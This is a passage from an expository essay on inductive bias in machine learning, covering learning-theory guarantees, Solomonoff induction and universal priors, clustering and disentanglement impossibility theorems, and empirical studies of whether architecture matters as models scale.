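If $\mathcal{H}$ contains only rules that use at most one input, the lamp program will choose "output $x_1$", since no other rule in the class fits all five cases. If $\mathcal{H}$ also contains rules that combine two inputs, more than one rule fits all five cases, and empirical risk minimization does not choose between them. Both runs use the same method and differ only in $\mathcal{H}$, which contains the assumptions about lamps.

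A general method of this kind can have a general justification. As Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, suppose that the training examples and all later cases are independent draws from one distribution $\mathcal{D}$. Suppose too that $\mathcal{H}$ has limited capacity, which means roughly that it isn't flexible enough to fit every labelling of ever larger sets of cases. Then, for a sample of size $m$, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

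$$L_{\mathcal{D}}\big(\mathrm{ERM}_{\mathcal{H}}(S)\big)\le \min_{h\in\mathcal{H}}L_{\mathcal{D}}(h)+2\,\epsilon(m,\delta),$$

where $L_{\mathcal{D}}$ is the chance of a mistake on a new case and $\epsilon$ shrinks as the sample grows. So the method will probably do nearly as well as the best rule in the class.

That best rule may still be poor. If blown fuses do put the lamp out, and all eight cases are equally common, every rule that uses only one input is wrong at least a quarter of the time. With a large sample, the method will end up near 25% error, and its training error will probably show this, but the method can't choose a rule outside the class.

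The guarantee is enough to show that minimizing training error is better than maximizing it, and that cross-validation is better than its opposite. It doesn't conflict with the no-free-lunch theorems, because it compares the method only with the rules it was given. It also fits Termine and colleagues' description of training as theory-indifferent, because assumptions about a subject enter through the class of rules and the data.

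Builders often choose a hypothesis class because it worked on earlier problems. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) prove in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that learning this bias from data also requires assumptions. Suppose a program has learned the complete tables of a thousand devices, each with three yes/no inputs. The next device could still have any of the 256 possible tables, since all of them are consistent with the first thousand. To predict the next table, the program needs some assumption about how devices resemble one another.

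Ebtekar and colleagues make the same point with a toy model of evolution. Each creature in an infinite population has a fixed response to each of 19 situations, out of 19 possible responses, and the population begins with every combination of responses in equal numbers. Every day the creatures face one situation, and only those with the right response survive. After three days, all the survivors respond correctly to the three situations they have met, but only 1 in 19 will survive a new situation on the fourth day, just as on the first. Selection can prepare the population for new situations only if the starting population is already uneven in a useful way. They suggest that in real biology, molecules form simple computing machines more readily than complicated ones.

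### A prior over all programs

The most ambitious attempt to find a bias suitable for every problem comes from Ray Solomonoff, who published it in 1964. It starts with a universal machine $U$, a computer that can run any program. Somebody feeds it random bits as its program, and the prior probability of a sequence $x$ is the chance that the output begins with $x$:

$$M_U(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x}2^{-|p|}.$$

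Here $|p|$ is the length of program $p$ in bits, and the sum leaves out any program that extends another one in it. Shorter programs contribute more to the sum. A string of a million zeros gets a high probability because a very short program prints it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than the record itself, because there are far fewer short programs than possible records. The length of the shortest program that prints $x$ is its Kolmogorov complexity, $K_U(x)$, and at most one string in 512 has a complexity ten or more bits below its length.

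To predict the next symbol, the learner compares the probabilities of the possible continuations. Solomonoff's prior is equivalent to a weighted mixture of predictors $\nu_i$, which include every predictor that a computer can run. Each has a positive weight $w_i$, so the mixture is never smaller than any one of its parts, and

$$-\log_2 M_U(x)\le-\log_2\nu_i(x)+\log_2\frac{1}{w_i}.$$

The negative logarithms measure the total penalty for assigning low probabilities to what happened. If a predictor has weight $2^{-20}$, the mixture's penalty can exceed that predictor's by at most 20 bits, whether the sequence has a thousand symbols or a billion. This bound holds on every sequence and for every competing program, so it seems to avoid the no-free-lunch theorems.

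Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, argues that the method does not learn without assumptions. It finds the right pattern only if a computer could have generated the sequence, or at least its probabilities. That is a very broad assumption, but it is still an assumption about the world. An argument that Hilary Putnam published in 1963 raises a more serious problem. For any predictor that a computer can run, a short program can produce a sequence that the predictor will never learn. At each step, the program computes the predictor's prediction and chooses a next symbol to which the predictor gave a probability of at most one half. So a universal predictor, one that can learn every computable sequence, can't be a computer program.

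People can approximate Solomonoff's prior, but they never know how close they are. An approximation that stops after a fixed number of steps is an ordinary program, so Putnam's argument applies to it. Sterkenburg adds that "approximate Solomonoff" is very weak advice, because any prediction program counts as an approximation under some choice of universal machine and stopping point.

### Which programs are short?

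The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. The usual reply is the invariance theorem. For any two universal machines $U$ and $V$, there is a constant $c$ such that, for every $x$,

$$K_U(x)\le K_V(x)+c.$$

The constant is the length of an interpreter that lets $U$ run programs written for $V$. With it, $U$ can run $V$'s shortest program for any sequence. The theorem also holds with $U$ and $V$ swapped, though the constant may differ, and neither constant depends on $x$. So if the two machines stay fixed while the sequence grows, the difference in complexity per symbol shrinks towards zero. A learner that starts with an unhelpful machine has descriptions that are longer by at most a constant, which matters less as the data accumulate.

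With limited data, description lengths can determine what a learner predicts. Suppose machine $U$ needs 3 bits to describe "output $x_1$" and 10 bits to describe "output $x_1$ and not $x_2$". Counting only those descriptions, it makes the first rule $2^{7}=128$ times as probable as the second. On machine $V$ the lengths are reversed, and so are the odds. Both rules fit the five training cases, so the data leave the odds unchanged, and the two learners confidently make opposite predictions about case 110. Observing the lamp in that case would show which prediction is right, but until then the prediction depends on the choice of machine.

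A gap of seven bits is small, since an interpreter might take thousands. Sterkenburg points out that once a sequence is fixed, machines can be chosen to make the difference in its complexity arbitrarily large. The theorem is therefore reassuring about the long run but doesn't limit the disagreement over a particular data set.

In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (2010), Markus Müller tried to determine, without relying on anyone's taste, whether one machine is more natural than the rest. He reasoned that an unnatural machine should be hard for other machines to imitate, so he let universal machines imitate one another at random and asked how often each would turn up in the long run. Stable long-run frequencies would have given every machine a natural weight, but he proved that none exist for the set of all machines. They can exist for some smaller sets, but someone has to choose the set.

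Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter's *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) shows that, depending on the choice of machine, a universal prior can spread its probability in any way over sequences of any fixed length. Ebtekar and colleagues, who include Hutter and defend universal induction, accept this result. The consequences are worse for a system that acts as well as predicts, such as AIXI, a theoretical agent that uses a universal prior to choose its actions. With an unlucky choice of machine, AIXI can begin nearly certain that any departure from its current behaviour leads to disaster. It then never tries anything else, so it never collects the data that would correct it.

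These results undermine the idea that Solomonoff's guarantee depends on simplicity, though they do not refute the guarantee itself. Any probability distribution corresponds to a code that gives shorter descriptions to more probable outcomes, so every prior is a preference for simplicity in some language. Sterkenburg argues that the guarantee comes from giving every predictor in the mixture some weight. That explains why the mixture eventually predicts about as well as each of them, but not why "output $x_1$" should start with more weight.

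Ebtekar and colleagues offer a new answer. They stop looking for a language that is simple in an absolute sense and ask which information a learner can already reach. The full text of *Hamlet* is long, for instance, but its title is enough for somebody who owns a copy. They call everything within a learner's reach its information vantage point and give the universal machine access to it as an extra input $q$. For any rival predictor with code $p$, they prove that

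$$L(M^q,x)-L(\mu_p,x)\le MI^{q}(p:x)+c,$$

where $L$ is the total penalty on data $x$, $\mu_p$ is the rival, and $MI^q(p:x)$ measures how much information about the data $p$ contains beyond what is in $q$. A rival can be much better only if someone has already put the relevant information into it, and they also prove that no small program can create such information from nothing.

This is probably the best available reply to the problem of choosing a machine, because it replaces a mathematical preference with a description of the learner's situation. But Ebtekar and colleagues say they can't be sure the predictions will be accurate, only that no realistic alternative would be much better. The predictor also needs unlimited computing time. And its vantage point may include textbooks, software and all the measurements that people thought worth recording. For the lamp, $q$ might contain an electrician's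 manual. This is a good way to choose between the two rules, but it relies on the theory already in that material.

### Whether real data are simple

The debate about universal priors is mostly about what a learner could prove in advance. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues at New York University, 2023) focuses instead on the problems people actually have. It argues that real data are far more orderly than a uniform average assumes, and that neural networks share a broad preference for order.

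They test the first claim by using trained models to compress labels. If a model $p$ gives the correct label $y_i$ a high probability, a suitable code can record that label very cheaply. Apart from small terms, the length of the shortest description of all the labels $Y$, given the inputs $X$, satisfies

$$K(Y\mid X)\lesssim\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2\frac{1}{p(y_i\mid x_i)}+K(p).$$

Suppose there are 10,000 yes/no labels, which normally take 10,000 bits. A model that gives each correct label a probability of 0.9 reduces this to about 1,520 bits. If the model takes 3,000 bits to describe, the total is about 4,520. If the labels came from coin tosses, the chance of compressing them this much would be less than 1 in $2^{5000}$. Goldblum and colleagues achieved large reductions on most of the tables they tried and on two standard collections of small photographs, so they could reject the uniform assumption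 for those data with extreme confidence.

This refutes the claim that real problems are a random draw from all possible ones, but Wolpert didn't make that claim. The data sets aren't a random draw from real problems either, since people tend to publish data sets whose labels they expect to depend on the inputs.

Goldblum and colleagues tested how widely one bias can apply by taking tables about subjects such as flight delays and clicks on advertisements, and turning each row into a small picture with one pixel per column. They then trained convolutional networks on the pictures. These networks are built on the assumption that neighbouring pixels are related, which was wrong here, as it would be for scrambled postal digits, but they still predicted well. A wrong architectural assumption can therefore remove a network's advantage without stopping it from learning.

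They explain this result with a bound on the error of a rule $h$ after training on $n$ examples. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R(h)\le\hat{R}(h)+\sqrt{\frac{K(h)\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $\hat{R}$ is the training error, $R$ the expected error on new cases from the same source, and $K(h)$ the length of a self-contained description of the rule. A rule that takes 1,000 bits to describe and has seen 100,000 examples will, with 99% probability, do at most about 6 percentage points worse on new cases than in training. The trained networks compressed well enough for such bounds to account for most of their performance on the tables.

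Goldblum and colleagues also looked for the bias in language models of the time. They generated number sequences from short formulas, such as $(2+i)\times i$, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15. The probability GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially as the sequence's shortest formula grew longer, and the largest version assigned simple sequences more probability than much smaller versions did. This preference might have come from GPT-3's training text. But when they generated short binary sequences with untrained, randomly initialized copies of GPT-2, repetitive sequences were also much more common than chance would predict, so some of the bias exists before training. Mingard and colleagues (2025) found something similar in fully connected networks, where random weights usually produce yes/no functions that a standard compression method can describe briefly.

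People often choose small models for small data sets and large models for large ones. Goldblum and colleagues think a program could do much of this work. They combined a small image network with a large one and added a penalty for relying on the large one. The combination did well on both small and large collections of photographs. They also calculate that if an analyst used 20,000 held-out examples to choose among 100 million models, there is a more than 99% probability that the chosen model's error on new cases would be within 3.4 percentage points of its held-out error.

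The calculation is sound, but it holds only if new cases come from the same source as the held-out ones. Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich (2026), in *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?*, describe how this can mislead physicists. A program may separate rare particle events from ordinary ones very well because the detector's calibration drifted as the rate of those events changed. Its rule could be short and pass every test on data from the same run, yet still be wrong about the physics, and only someone who knows about the detector would suspect it. Grosso and colleagues count inductive bias among the limits that neither larger models nor better optimization can remove.

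Goldblum and colleagues recommend a flexible model with a mild preference for simple solutions. That preference has been successful, but it is a bias, and they do not claim to have removed the need for one. Ebtekar and colleagues agree with much of this but ask what the data are simple relative to, and why that should continue. If the answer is that simplicity has worked so far, the problem of the thousand devices arises again.

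In *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) criticize a common explanation of why modern networks often fit their training data perfectly and still do well on new cases. The explanation is that training finds the simplest of the perfect fits. In the classical theory, "simple" describes a whole class of rules, and a theorem connects the simplicity of the class to a small gap between training error and true error. The newer explanations call a single rule simple. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that no theorem connects this kind of simplicity to success on new cases, and that using the familiar word makes the missing step easy to overlook.

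The bound that Goldblum and colleagues use contains the description length of a single rule, but it holds for any code fixed before seeing the data, even one that gives short descriptions to bizarre rules, so it is not the missing theorem. It works because only a few rules can have short descriptions, which makes it unlikely that any of them fits a large sample by luck. The bound does not imply that a rule with a short description is likely to fit.

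Ebtekar and colleagues have a neat example of this gap. A learner has to predict a number from 0 to 18 for each input from 0 to 18, using arithmetic that starts again at 0 after 18. It has seen that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. The rule $f_1(x)=x$ fits, and so does

$$f_2(x)=x+(x-4)(x-8)(x-11) .$$

For the input 0, the first rule predicts 0 and the second predicts 9. The first belongs to the class of rules $a_1x+a_0$, which has $19^2=361$ members. The second multiplies out to $x^3-4x^2-6x+9$, so it belongs to the class $x^3-4x^2+a_1x+a_0$, which also has 361 members. If a learner had fixed either class in advance, the theory would give the same guarantee against fitting by luck. Most people would choose $f_1$, probably rightly, but the size of its class isn't the reason.

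In *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg defends limiting the hypothesis class, or trading some fit for simplicity, so that training error is a reliable guide to error on new data. The argument doesn't assume that the world is simple, and it doesn't guarantee low error.

### Learning without labels

Methods that learn without labels also need assumptions. In all these examples somebody supplied the right answers, but many methods look for structure in unlabeled data. One of these is UMAP, which is used to make many plots of cells, and it still has to be given a measure of distance. Two impossibility theorems show that a measure of distance is not enough.

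Jon Kleinberg proved the first in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering* (2002). Clustering means dividing items into groups using only the distances between them. He listed three modest requirements:

- Scale invariance: changing the unit of distance, say from kilometres to miles, should not change the groups.
- Richness: every possible grouping should result from some set of distances.
- Consistency: if items in the same group move closer together and items in different groups move further apart, the groups should stay the same.

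He proved that no method can meet all three if there are at least two items. Richness guarantees that the method leaves every item on its own for some set of distances and puts all the items together for another. Multiplying the second set by a large enough number makes every distance greater than in the first set. By scale invariance, the items stay together. But the new distances also result from moving the separate items in the first set further apart, so by consistency the items must stay separate.

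Any two of the requirements are compatible. Imagine three towns on a straight road, at 0, 5 and 12 kilometres, and a method that joins the nearest towns first. It needs a rule for when to stop:

- Stopping at two groups joins the first two towns. But this rule always returns two groups, even when one or three would make more sense, so it fails richness.
- Joining towns less than 6 units apart gives the same answer in kilometres. In miles the gaps are about 3.1 and 4.3, so all three towns join, and the rule fails scale invariance.
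- Joining towns closer than a third of the greatest distance leaves all three separate, because the limit is 4 kilometres. If the last town moves out to 20 kilometres, the limit rises to about 6.7 and the first two join, which violates consistency.

Kleinberg proved that no clustering method can have all three properties, so choosing a method includes choosing which one to give up. That choice need not be arbitrary. An analyst who knows that there are two groups, or that 6 kilometres is a comfortable walk, has a good reason to use a rule based on that knowledge. One can also reasonably doubt the third requirement, since moving one town far away can make the other two look like a pair. Shai Ben-David and Margareta Ackerman showed in 2008 that similar requirements are compatible when they apply to a measure of how good a grouping is, rather than to the method that produces it.

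The other theorem is about representations, the patterns of numbers by which a model encodes its inputs. In a disentangled representation, each number tracks one feature of the scene, such as an object's size or brightness. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019), Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved that learning such a representation from unlabelled pictures, as many researchers had hoped a network could, is impossible without assumptions about both the models and the data.

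A simple case shows the reason. Suppose a program draws circles, using $z_1$ for size and $z_2$ for brightness, and draws both numbers independently from the same bell curve with mean 0. Define

$$u_1=\frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt{2}},\qquad u_2=\frac{z_1-z_2}{\sqrt{2}} .$$

These two numbers are also independent and follow the same bell curve. A second program could draw $u_1$ and $u_2$ at random, convert them back into size and brightness, and produce the same distribution of pictures. Each number controls one feature in the first program but changes both in the second. Even with infinitely many pictures, a learner couldn't tell which program made them. Locatello and colleagues proved that alternatives that mix the factors like this exist for any two or more independent factors with a smooth enough distribution, not only for bell curves.

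The theorem leaves open whether real networks and real pictures might favour the separate features. To find out, the group trained more than 12,000 models on seven data sets, using the most prominent methods of the time. The data sets (dSprites among them) came with a record of the true factors, so the researchers could score the results afterwards. Some models separated the features well. But the random starting weights and the settings often mattered more than the method, and the researchers found no reliable way to pick out the good models without the true factors. Models that separated the features better did not clearly need fewer examples to learn later tasks.

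These experiments tested particular methods on fairly simple pictures, so they can't rule out a better method. The theorem implies only that a better method would need some further assumption or information, though perhaps not much. In 2020 Locatello and another group of colleagues showed that, under certain conditions, pairs of pictures can be enough if the learner is given the number of factors that differ between the two, even without their identities. Collecting such pairs is much less work than labelling every picture, but someone needs a reason to think that most of the scene stayed the same, as it usually does between neighbouring frames of a film.

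## Whether architecture matters less as systems grow

A learner needs some inductive bias, but with enough data and computing power, very different architectures might learn the same things. Their designers' assumptions would then have little effect on the result. People who expect this often cite a short essay by the AI researcher Richard Sutton.

### Sutton's bitter lesson

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, describes a pattern that recurred over 70 years of AI research. Researchers built their own knowledge of a subject into their programs, which helped at first. Then computing power got cheaper, and a more general method that could use more of it overtook them. Sutton thinks researchers repeat this mistake because they plan as if the available computing power were fixed, when it grows enormously in only slightly more time than a typical project takes. Built-in knowledge also tends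 to complicate a program in ways that make it harder to scale up.

In chess, the methods that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode the special structure of the game. Search and learning from self-play succeeded in Go about 20 years later. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Early vision programs were designed to look for edges or cylinders, but modern neural networks are not. Sutton concludes that builders should supply only general methods for finding structure, mainly search and learning, and leave out their ideas about space, objects and symmetries. In *A Better Lesson*, a reply published a week later, the roboticist Rodney Brooks remarked that this conclusion suited the thinking of many newcomers to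 AI.

Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" is a good argument against encoding expert knowledge by hand, but design still matters a great deal on his account, because some methods keep improving with more computing power and others level off. His examples are also fairly alike in having clear measures of success, such as winning a game or recognizing a word, so researchers could see which method was ahead. In one example, the move away from built-in knowledge was still incomplete in 2019, because the vision networks he praised used convolution, which builds in an assumption about space.

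### From convolution to attention

Convolution, as in the postal digit reader, builds in the assumptions that nearby pixels are related and that a pattern useful in one part of the image is useful anywhere in it. If an object moves, the network's response to it moves too.

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, removed most of this. They used a transformer, an architecture that other researchers had designed for translating text, and changed it as little as possible. Their vision transformer cuts an image into squares, typically of 16 by 16 pixels, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels becomes a sequence of 196 squares. The network turns the pixels of each square into a list of numbers, using the same learned weights for every square, and adds another learned list that marks the square's position. Call the result $z_i$. The squares then exchange information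 through attention:

$$z_i'=\sum_j A_{ij}\,Vz_j,\qquad A_{ij}=\frac{\exp\!\big(Qz_i\cdot Kz_j/\sqrt{D}\big)}{\sum_l\exp\!\big(Qz_i\cdot Kz_l/\sqrt{D}\big)} .$$

Training sets the matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, and $D$ is the length of the list $Qz_i$. The number $A_{ij}$ is the share of attention that square $i$ gives to square $j$. In a convolution, the weight on a neighbour depends only on its relative position, so it is the same for every image. In attention, the weight depends on what the two squares contain, and a square can draw on any other at any distance. The position lists initially contain no information about which squares are adjacent, so the network has to learn that from the images.

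The transformer keeps some of the old assumption because it still treats the pixels in each square as a unit. If somebody rearranged the 196 squares in the same way in every image, it should learn just as well, but it would lose an advantage if they scattered the pixels of each square across the whole image.

Dosovitskiy and colleagues compared transformers with convolutional networks on training sets of different sizes. After training on 1.3 million photographs, the convolutional networks did better. The group then used random subsets of Google's private collection of 303 million labelled images to find how much data transformers needed to overtake them. A transformer did much worse than a convolutional network that needed about the same computing power when both were trained on 9 million images, but did better when they were trained on 90 million or more. The largest transformer reached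 88.55% accuracy on ImageNet, against 87.54% for a large convolutional network trained on the same private collection, and took about a quarter of the computing time.

The trained transformer had also learned some of the assumptions built into convolution. Squares close together, or in the same row or column, ended up with similar position lists. In the early layers, some parts of the attention mechanism used only nearby squares, while others used most of the image. Dosovitskiy and colleagues concluded that "large scale training trumps inductive bias".

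This is strong evidence that a very large set of examples can replace a built-in assumption about neighbouring pixels. But the choice of architecture still mattered at the largest scale tested. In a controlled comparison on the largest data set, the transformer matched the convolutional network's performance with a quarter to a half of the computing power. With only a million images, the convolutional network would have been the better choice.

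### What AlphaZero and AlphaFold 3 still contained

What DeepMind's programmers built into their Go program complicates Sutton's Go example. The program, AlphaGo Zero, learned the game in 2017 by playing against itself, without records of human games, and its makers described it as starting "tabula rasa", or from a blank slate. AlphaZero extended the method to chess and the Japanese game shogi. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, lists what the programmers had built in before the learning began.

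DeepMind gave AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero the rules and the layout of the board. It used convolutional layers because a group of stones usually has much the same significance wherever it lies. AlphaGo Zero also used the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go position doesn't change its value, but DeepMind left this assumption out of AlphaZero's chess, where it would be false. Both programs had built-in Monte Carlo tree search, which tries sequences of moves and replies and keeps statistics on the results. The programs did not learn any of this from experience. Marcus contrasts them with DeepMind's earlier system for Atari video games, which received only the pixels, the score and the possible joystick moves. He suspects that the Atari system would have failed at Go, though he had no experiment to show it.

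Marcus and Sutton largely agree about what the programs contained. Both mention the search, but Marcus counts it as built-in machinery that a blank slate wouldn't have, while Sutton counts it as one of the two general methods that builders should rely on. Sutton has a point, because tree search isn't specific to Go. But it does assume that a problem consists of distinct moves whose consequences the program can work out in advance, which isn't true of many problems.

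Later work removed more of the built-in machinery on Marcus's list than he expected. He had thought that a single system for both Atari and board games would probably need more of it than either of the separate systems had. But in 2019 DeepMind's MuZero did well at Atari games, Go, chess and shogi. It kept the tree search but learned to predict the consequences of its moves, without being given the rules to search with.

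Another way to remove an assumption from an architecture is to put it into the training data, as Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs did with AlphaFold 3, released in 2024. In AlphaFold 2, the equations of the last stage guaranteed that turning a protein in space would not change its predicted shape. AlphaFold 3 predicts the positions of atoms directly, using a network without this guarantee. The training program rotates and shifts the molecules at random so that the network learns to treat every orientation alike. Its designers therefore still relied on the belief that orientation doesn't matter. The builders of LeNet 5 also put an assumption into the data when they added shifted digits.

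A built-in symmetry holds exactly for every rotation, including those absent from the training data, whereas a learned symmetry is approximate. AlphaFold 3's designers accepted the approximation in exchange for a simpler network that can handle many kinds of molecule. They kept some geometry in the architecture, which still updates its table of pairs in triangles. AlphaFold 3 gives some support to Sutton's advice about symmetries, but it doesn't show that a system can do without the symmetry assumption.

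### What it would mean for architecture to matter less

Researchers often describe the benefits of scale with a formula, which makes it possible to say more exactly what "matters less" could mean. *How to scale your HEP ML models* (2026), a guide for high-energy physicists, writes the lowest error that a family of models can reach with computing power $C$ as

$$L^{*}(C)=L_\infty+\left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{\gamma} .$$

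Here $L_\infty$ is the minimum error, which more computing power cannot reduce, and $C_c$ and $\gamma$ describe how the error approaches it. Suppose two architectures have the same $L_\infty$ and $\gamma$, but one has twice the $C_c$. The difference in error shrinks towards zero as both systems grow. But the worse design always needs twice as much computing power to reach the same error, and the extra expense grows with scale. If the values of $L_\infty$ differ, the difference in error does not shrink to zero. If the values of $\gamma$ differ, the relative advantage of one design grows with scale.

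In the guide, physicists trained transformers on about 11 billion simulated jets, which are sprays of particles from a collision, to identify the particle behind each jet. Giving the network inputs closer to the raw detector readings lowered its error, while $\gamma$ hardly changed. Training it on related tasks at the same time also lowered its error on the main task, even after accounting for the extra computing power. The choice of inputs and training objective therefore continued to matter over the range they studied. They also found that below a few hundred million jets, a model's error is a poor predictor of how well its design will do with far more computing power, so a comparison between small models can make a design look better or worse than it would prove at larger scale.

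### Tests on language models

Most large language models are transformers, which can use attention to look back at each earlier word separately. Alternatives such as Mamba and RWKV instead keep a running summary of fixed size, as older recurrent networks did. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, tested whether this difference affects how models learn.

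They trained six models of each kind, with 130 to 169 million parameters. They trained every model on the same web text in the same order, for 4,000 steps, or about 2.1 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The researchers saved each model 73 times during training, and at each point recorded the probability it gave to tens of thousands of words in ordinary sentences. They compared these probabilities with simple statistics, including how common a word is and how often it follows the one, two, three or four words before it.

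All three architectures went through the same phases. Early on, their predictions mostly followed word frequency. Then they followed pairs of words most closely, then groups of three, and so on. From step 80 onwards, the probabilities from the different architectures had a correlation of at least 0.93. Published transformers with 14 million to 12 billion parameters went through similar phases, although the larger ones moved further from the simplest statistics. Word frequency, word sequences and similarity of meaning to the context explained up to 98% of the variation in the models' predictions.

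This is good evidence that the early course of learning depends more on the text and the task than on the architecture. But the models trained side by side also had the same tokenizer and training objective, which makes their agreement less surprising. The test also measured predictions of words within single sentences. Any of the three designs can learn that "tea" often follows "cup of", but this test wouldn't show a difference in how well they use something from a few pages earlier.

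Such a difference did appear in a much larger experiment. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) reports 64 training runs, with models of 1.3, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Each run used one or two trillion tokens, and a run at the largest size cost roughly $100,000. Allen-Zhu compared transformers with three types of "linear" model, which compress earlier text into a memory of fixed size, as Mamba does. He tuned the learning rate for every model and kept the training data the same, because a new design can easily look better than a carelessly tuned old one.

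He also tested an addition of his own, called Canon layers. If $h_t$ is the list of numbers that a model holds for token $t$, a Canon layer mixes in the lists for the three tokens before it:

$$h_t' = h_t + \sum_{s=0}^{3} w_s\odot h_{t-s} .$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies the lists entry by entry, and the weights $w$ are learned. The layer is a very small convolution along the text, based on the belief that neighbouring words are worth combining. It adds at most 0.15% to a transformer's parameters. The scores below are percentages. The first pair of columns gives the average over 13 tests of knowledge and common sense, and the second pair gives the score on one of those tests, a wide-ranging exam called MMLU.

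| Parameters and training tokens | Average, plain | Average, with Canon | MMLU, plain | MMLU, with Canon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion, 1 trillion | 57.7 | 58.9 | 44.5 | 47.0 |
| 1.3 billion, 2 trillion | 57.7 | 58.7 | 45.5 | 46.8 |
| 3 billion, 1 trillion | 62.3 | 63.8 | 53.2 | 56.1 |
| 8 billion, 1 trillion | 66.9 | 67.7 | 60.6 | 62.4 |

For the smallest transformer, adding Canon layers helped more than doubling the training text. At the largest size, the version with Canon layers reached the same MMLU score with about 30% fewer tokens. In every row of the table, the worst run with Canon layers had a higher average than the best run without them.

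In an earlier study with only 100 billion tokens, random variation between runs had hidden most differences between architectures, so in this case more training made the effect of design easier to see. But Allen-Zhu was testing his own invention, and he ran each transformer only twice, with two learning rates. The improved transformers also used a modified method of marking word positions, so the Canon layers may not account for all of the gain. That gain was smaller at 8 billion parameters than at 3 billion, but three sizes aren't enough to establish a trend.

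Some elaborate differences between architectures turned out to matter little. Two of the three linear models, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba2, update their memory by more complicated rules than the third, gated linear attention. Once all three had Canon layers, gated linear attention matched Gated DeltaNet and beat Mamba2 at every size. Allen-Zhu suspects that the complicated rules had mostly helped the models combine neighbouring words.

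On the standard tests, the linear models equalled or beat the transformers. Allen-Zhu then gave each model a short text that stated somebody's birth year among 500 tokens of other material, and asked for the year. Every linear model did worse than the transformers of its size, probably because a fixed-size memory has to discard information before the question arrives, whereas attention can look back at the earlier text. The models were fresh from pretraining and small by current standards, so the exact results are weak evidence about the best systems in use. But they show that two designs with similar average scores can differ in what they can do.

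Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases*, asked whether one general design suits every kind of text. They trained more than 6,000 small transformers, with 40 to 120 million parameters, on seven data sets of English, computer code and mathematics. They replaced the fixed curve that each unit applies with a trainable one described by 64 numbers, and added a second trainable curve to the attention layers. After tuning both curves on one data set, they froze them and trained new models from scratch, on the same data set or another, keeping only the 128 numbers that described the curves.

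On all seven data sets, the models with curves tuned to that data set did better than a strong standard transformer. Curves tuned on English also helped with code, and did about as well as the standard ones in mathematics. Curves tuned on mathematics did worse than the standard ones on English and code, and many didn't transfer even from one type of mathematics question to another. When the researchers scrambled the tokens in the tuning text, the curves did very poorly, so they must normally reflect something about the order of the text and not just its vocabulary.

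Here a program chose its own inductive bias, as Goldblum and colleagues recommended. It found a good curve for mathematics without anyone needing a theory of mathematics, though someone still had to decide that mathematics and English were separate domains. The models were also tiny, and most comparisons measured prediction error instead of performance on useful tasks. The advantage might disappear in a model a thousand times larger.

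### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Even if architectures differ in the computing power they need and in what they do well, they might still converge on the same representation of the world. Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed this in 2024 as the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They suggested that as neural networks become more capable, their representations approach a shared statistical model of reality, even if the networks have different architectures, training objectives and types of data. The name refers to Plato's idea that what we see are shadows of a single underlying reality. If photographs and sentences are both shadows of the same world, good models of either might represent that world in the same way.

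Researchers can't compare two representations number by number, because the thousandth number in one model has no particular connection with the thousandth in another. They compare relations between inputs instead. Huh and colleagues gave photographs to vision models and the matching captions to language models. For each photograph, they listed the $k$ others that a vision model placed nearest to it, and did the same for its caption in a language model. The score is the average overlap of the lists:

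$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N^A_k(i)\cap N^B_k(i)|}{k} ,$$

where $N^A_k(i)$ is the list for item $i$ in model $A$ and $n$ is the number of items. They found that the overlap grew with the models' capability.

Another common measure is centered kernel alignment, or CKA, which takes account of all the items at once. For each model, the researcher makes a table $K$ of how similar the model finds every two items, subtracts the average levels, and computes

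$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}K^A_{ij}K^B_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}(K^A_{ij})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}(K^B_{ij})^2}} .$$

The score is 1 if the tables match up to a change of scale. Gröger, Wen and Brbić point out in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) that the score isn't 0 when the models have nothing in common. Suppose each model gives each of $n$ items a list of $d$ random numbers. Each item is very similar to itself in both tables, so the tables agree along the diagonal, and the score is roughly $d/(n+d)$. With 1,000 items and 1,000 numbers per item, that is about 0.5. Larger models usually have longer lists, so their scores can rise even if the models are no more alike. Chance agreement raises neighbour overlap much less, since the expected overlap for $k$ neighbours is $k/(n-1)$, or 1% for 10 neighbours among 1,001 items.

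Gröger and colleagues also found that depth can inflate similarity scores. Each layer of a network has its own representation, and researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks allow 144 comparisons and two 48-layer networks allow 2,304, so deeper networks have more chances of a high score.

To correct for both effects, they shuffled the items of one model, so that a photograph of a dog might go with a caption about a bridge, and recomputed the score, including the search for the best layers. Repeating this many times gives a threshold $c$ that unrelated representations rarely exceed. The calibrated score is

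$$\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{s-c}{1-c}\right) .$$

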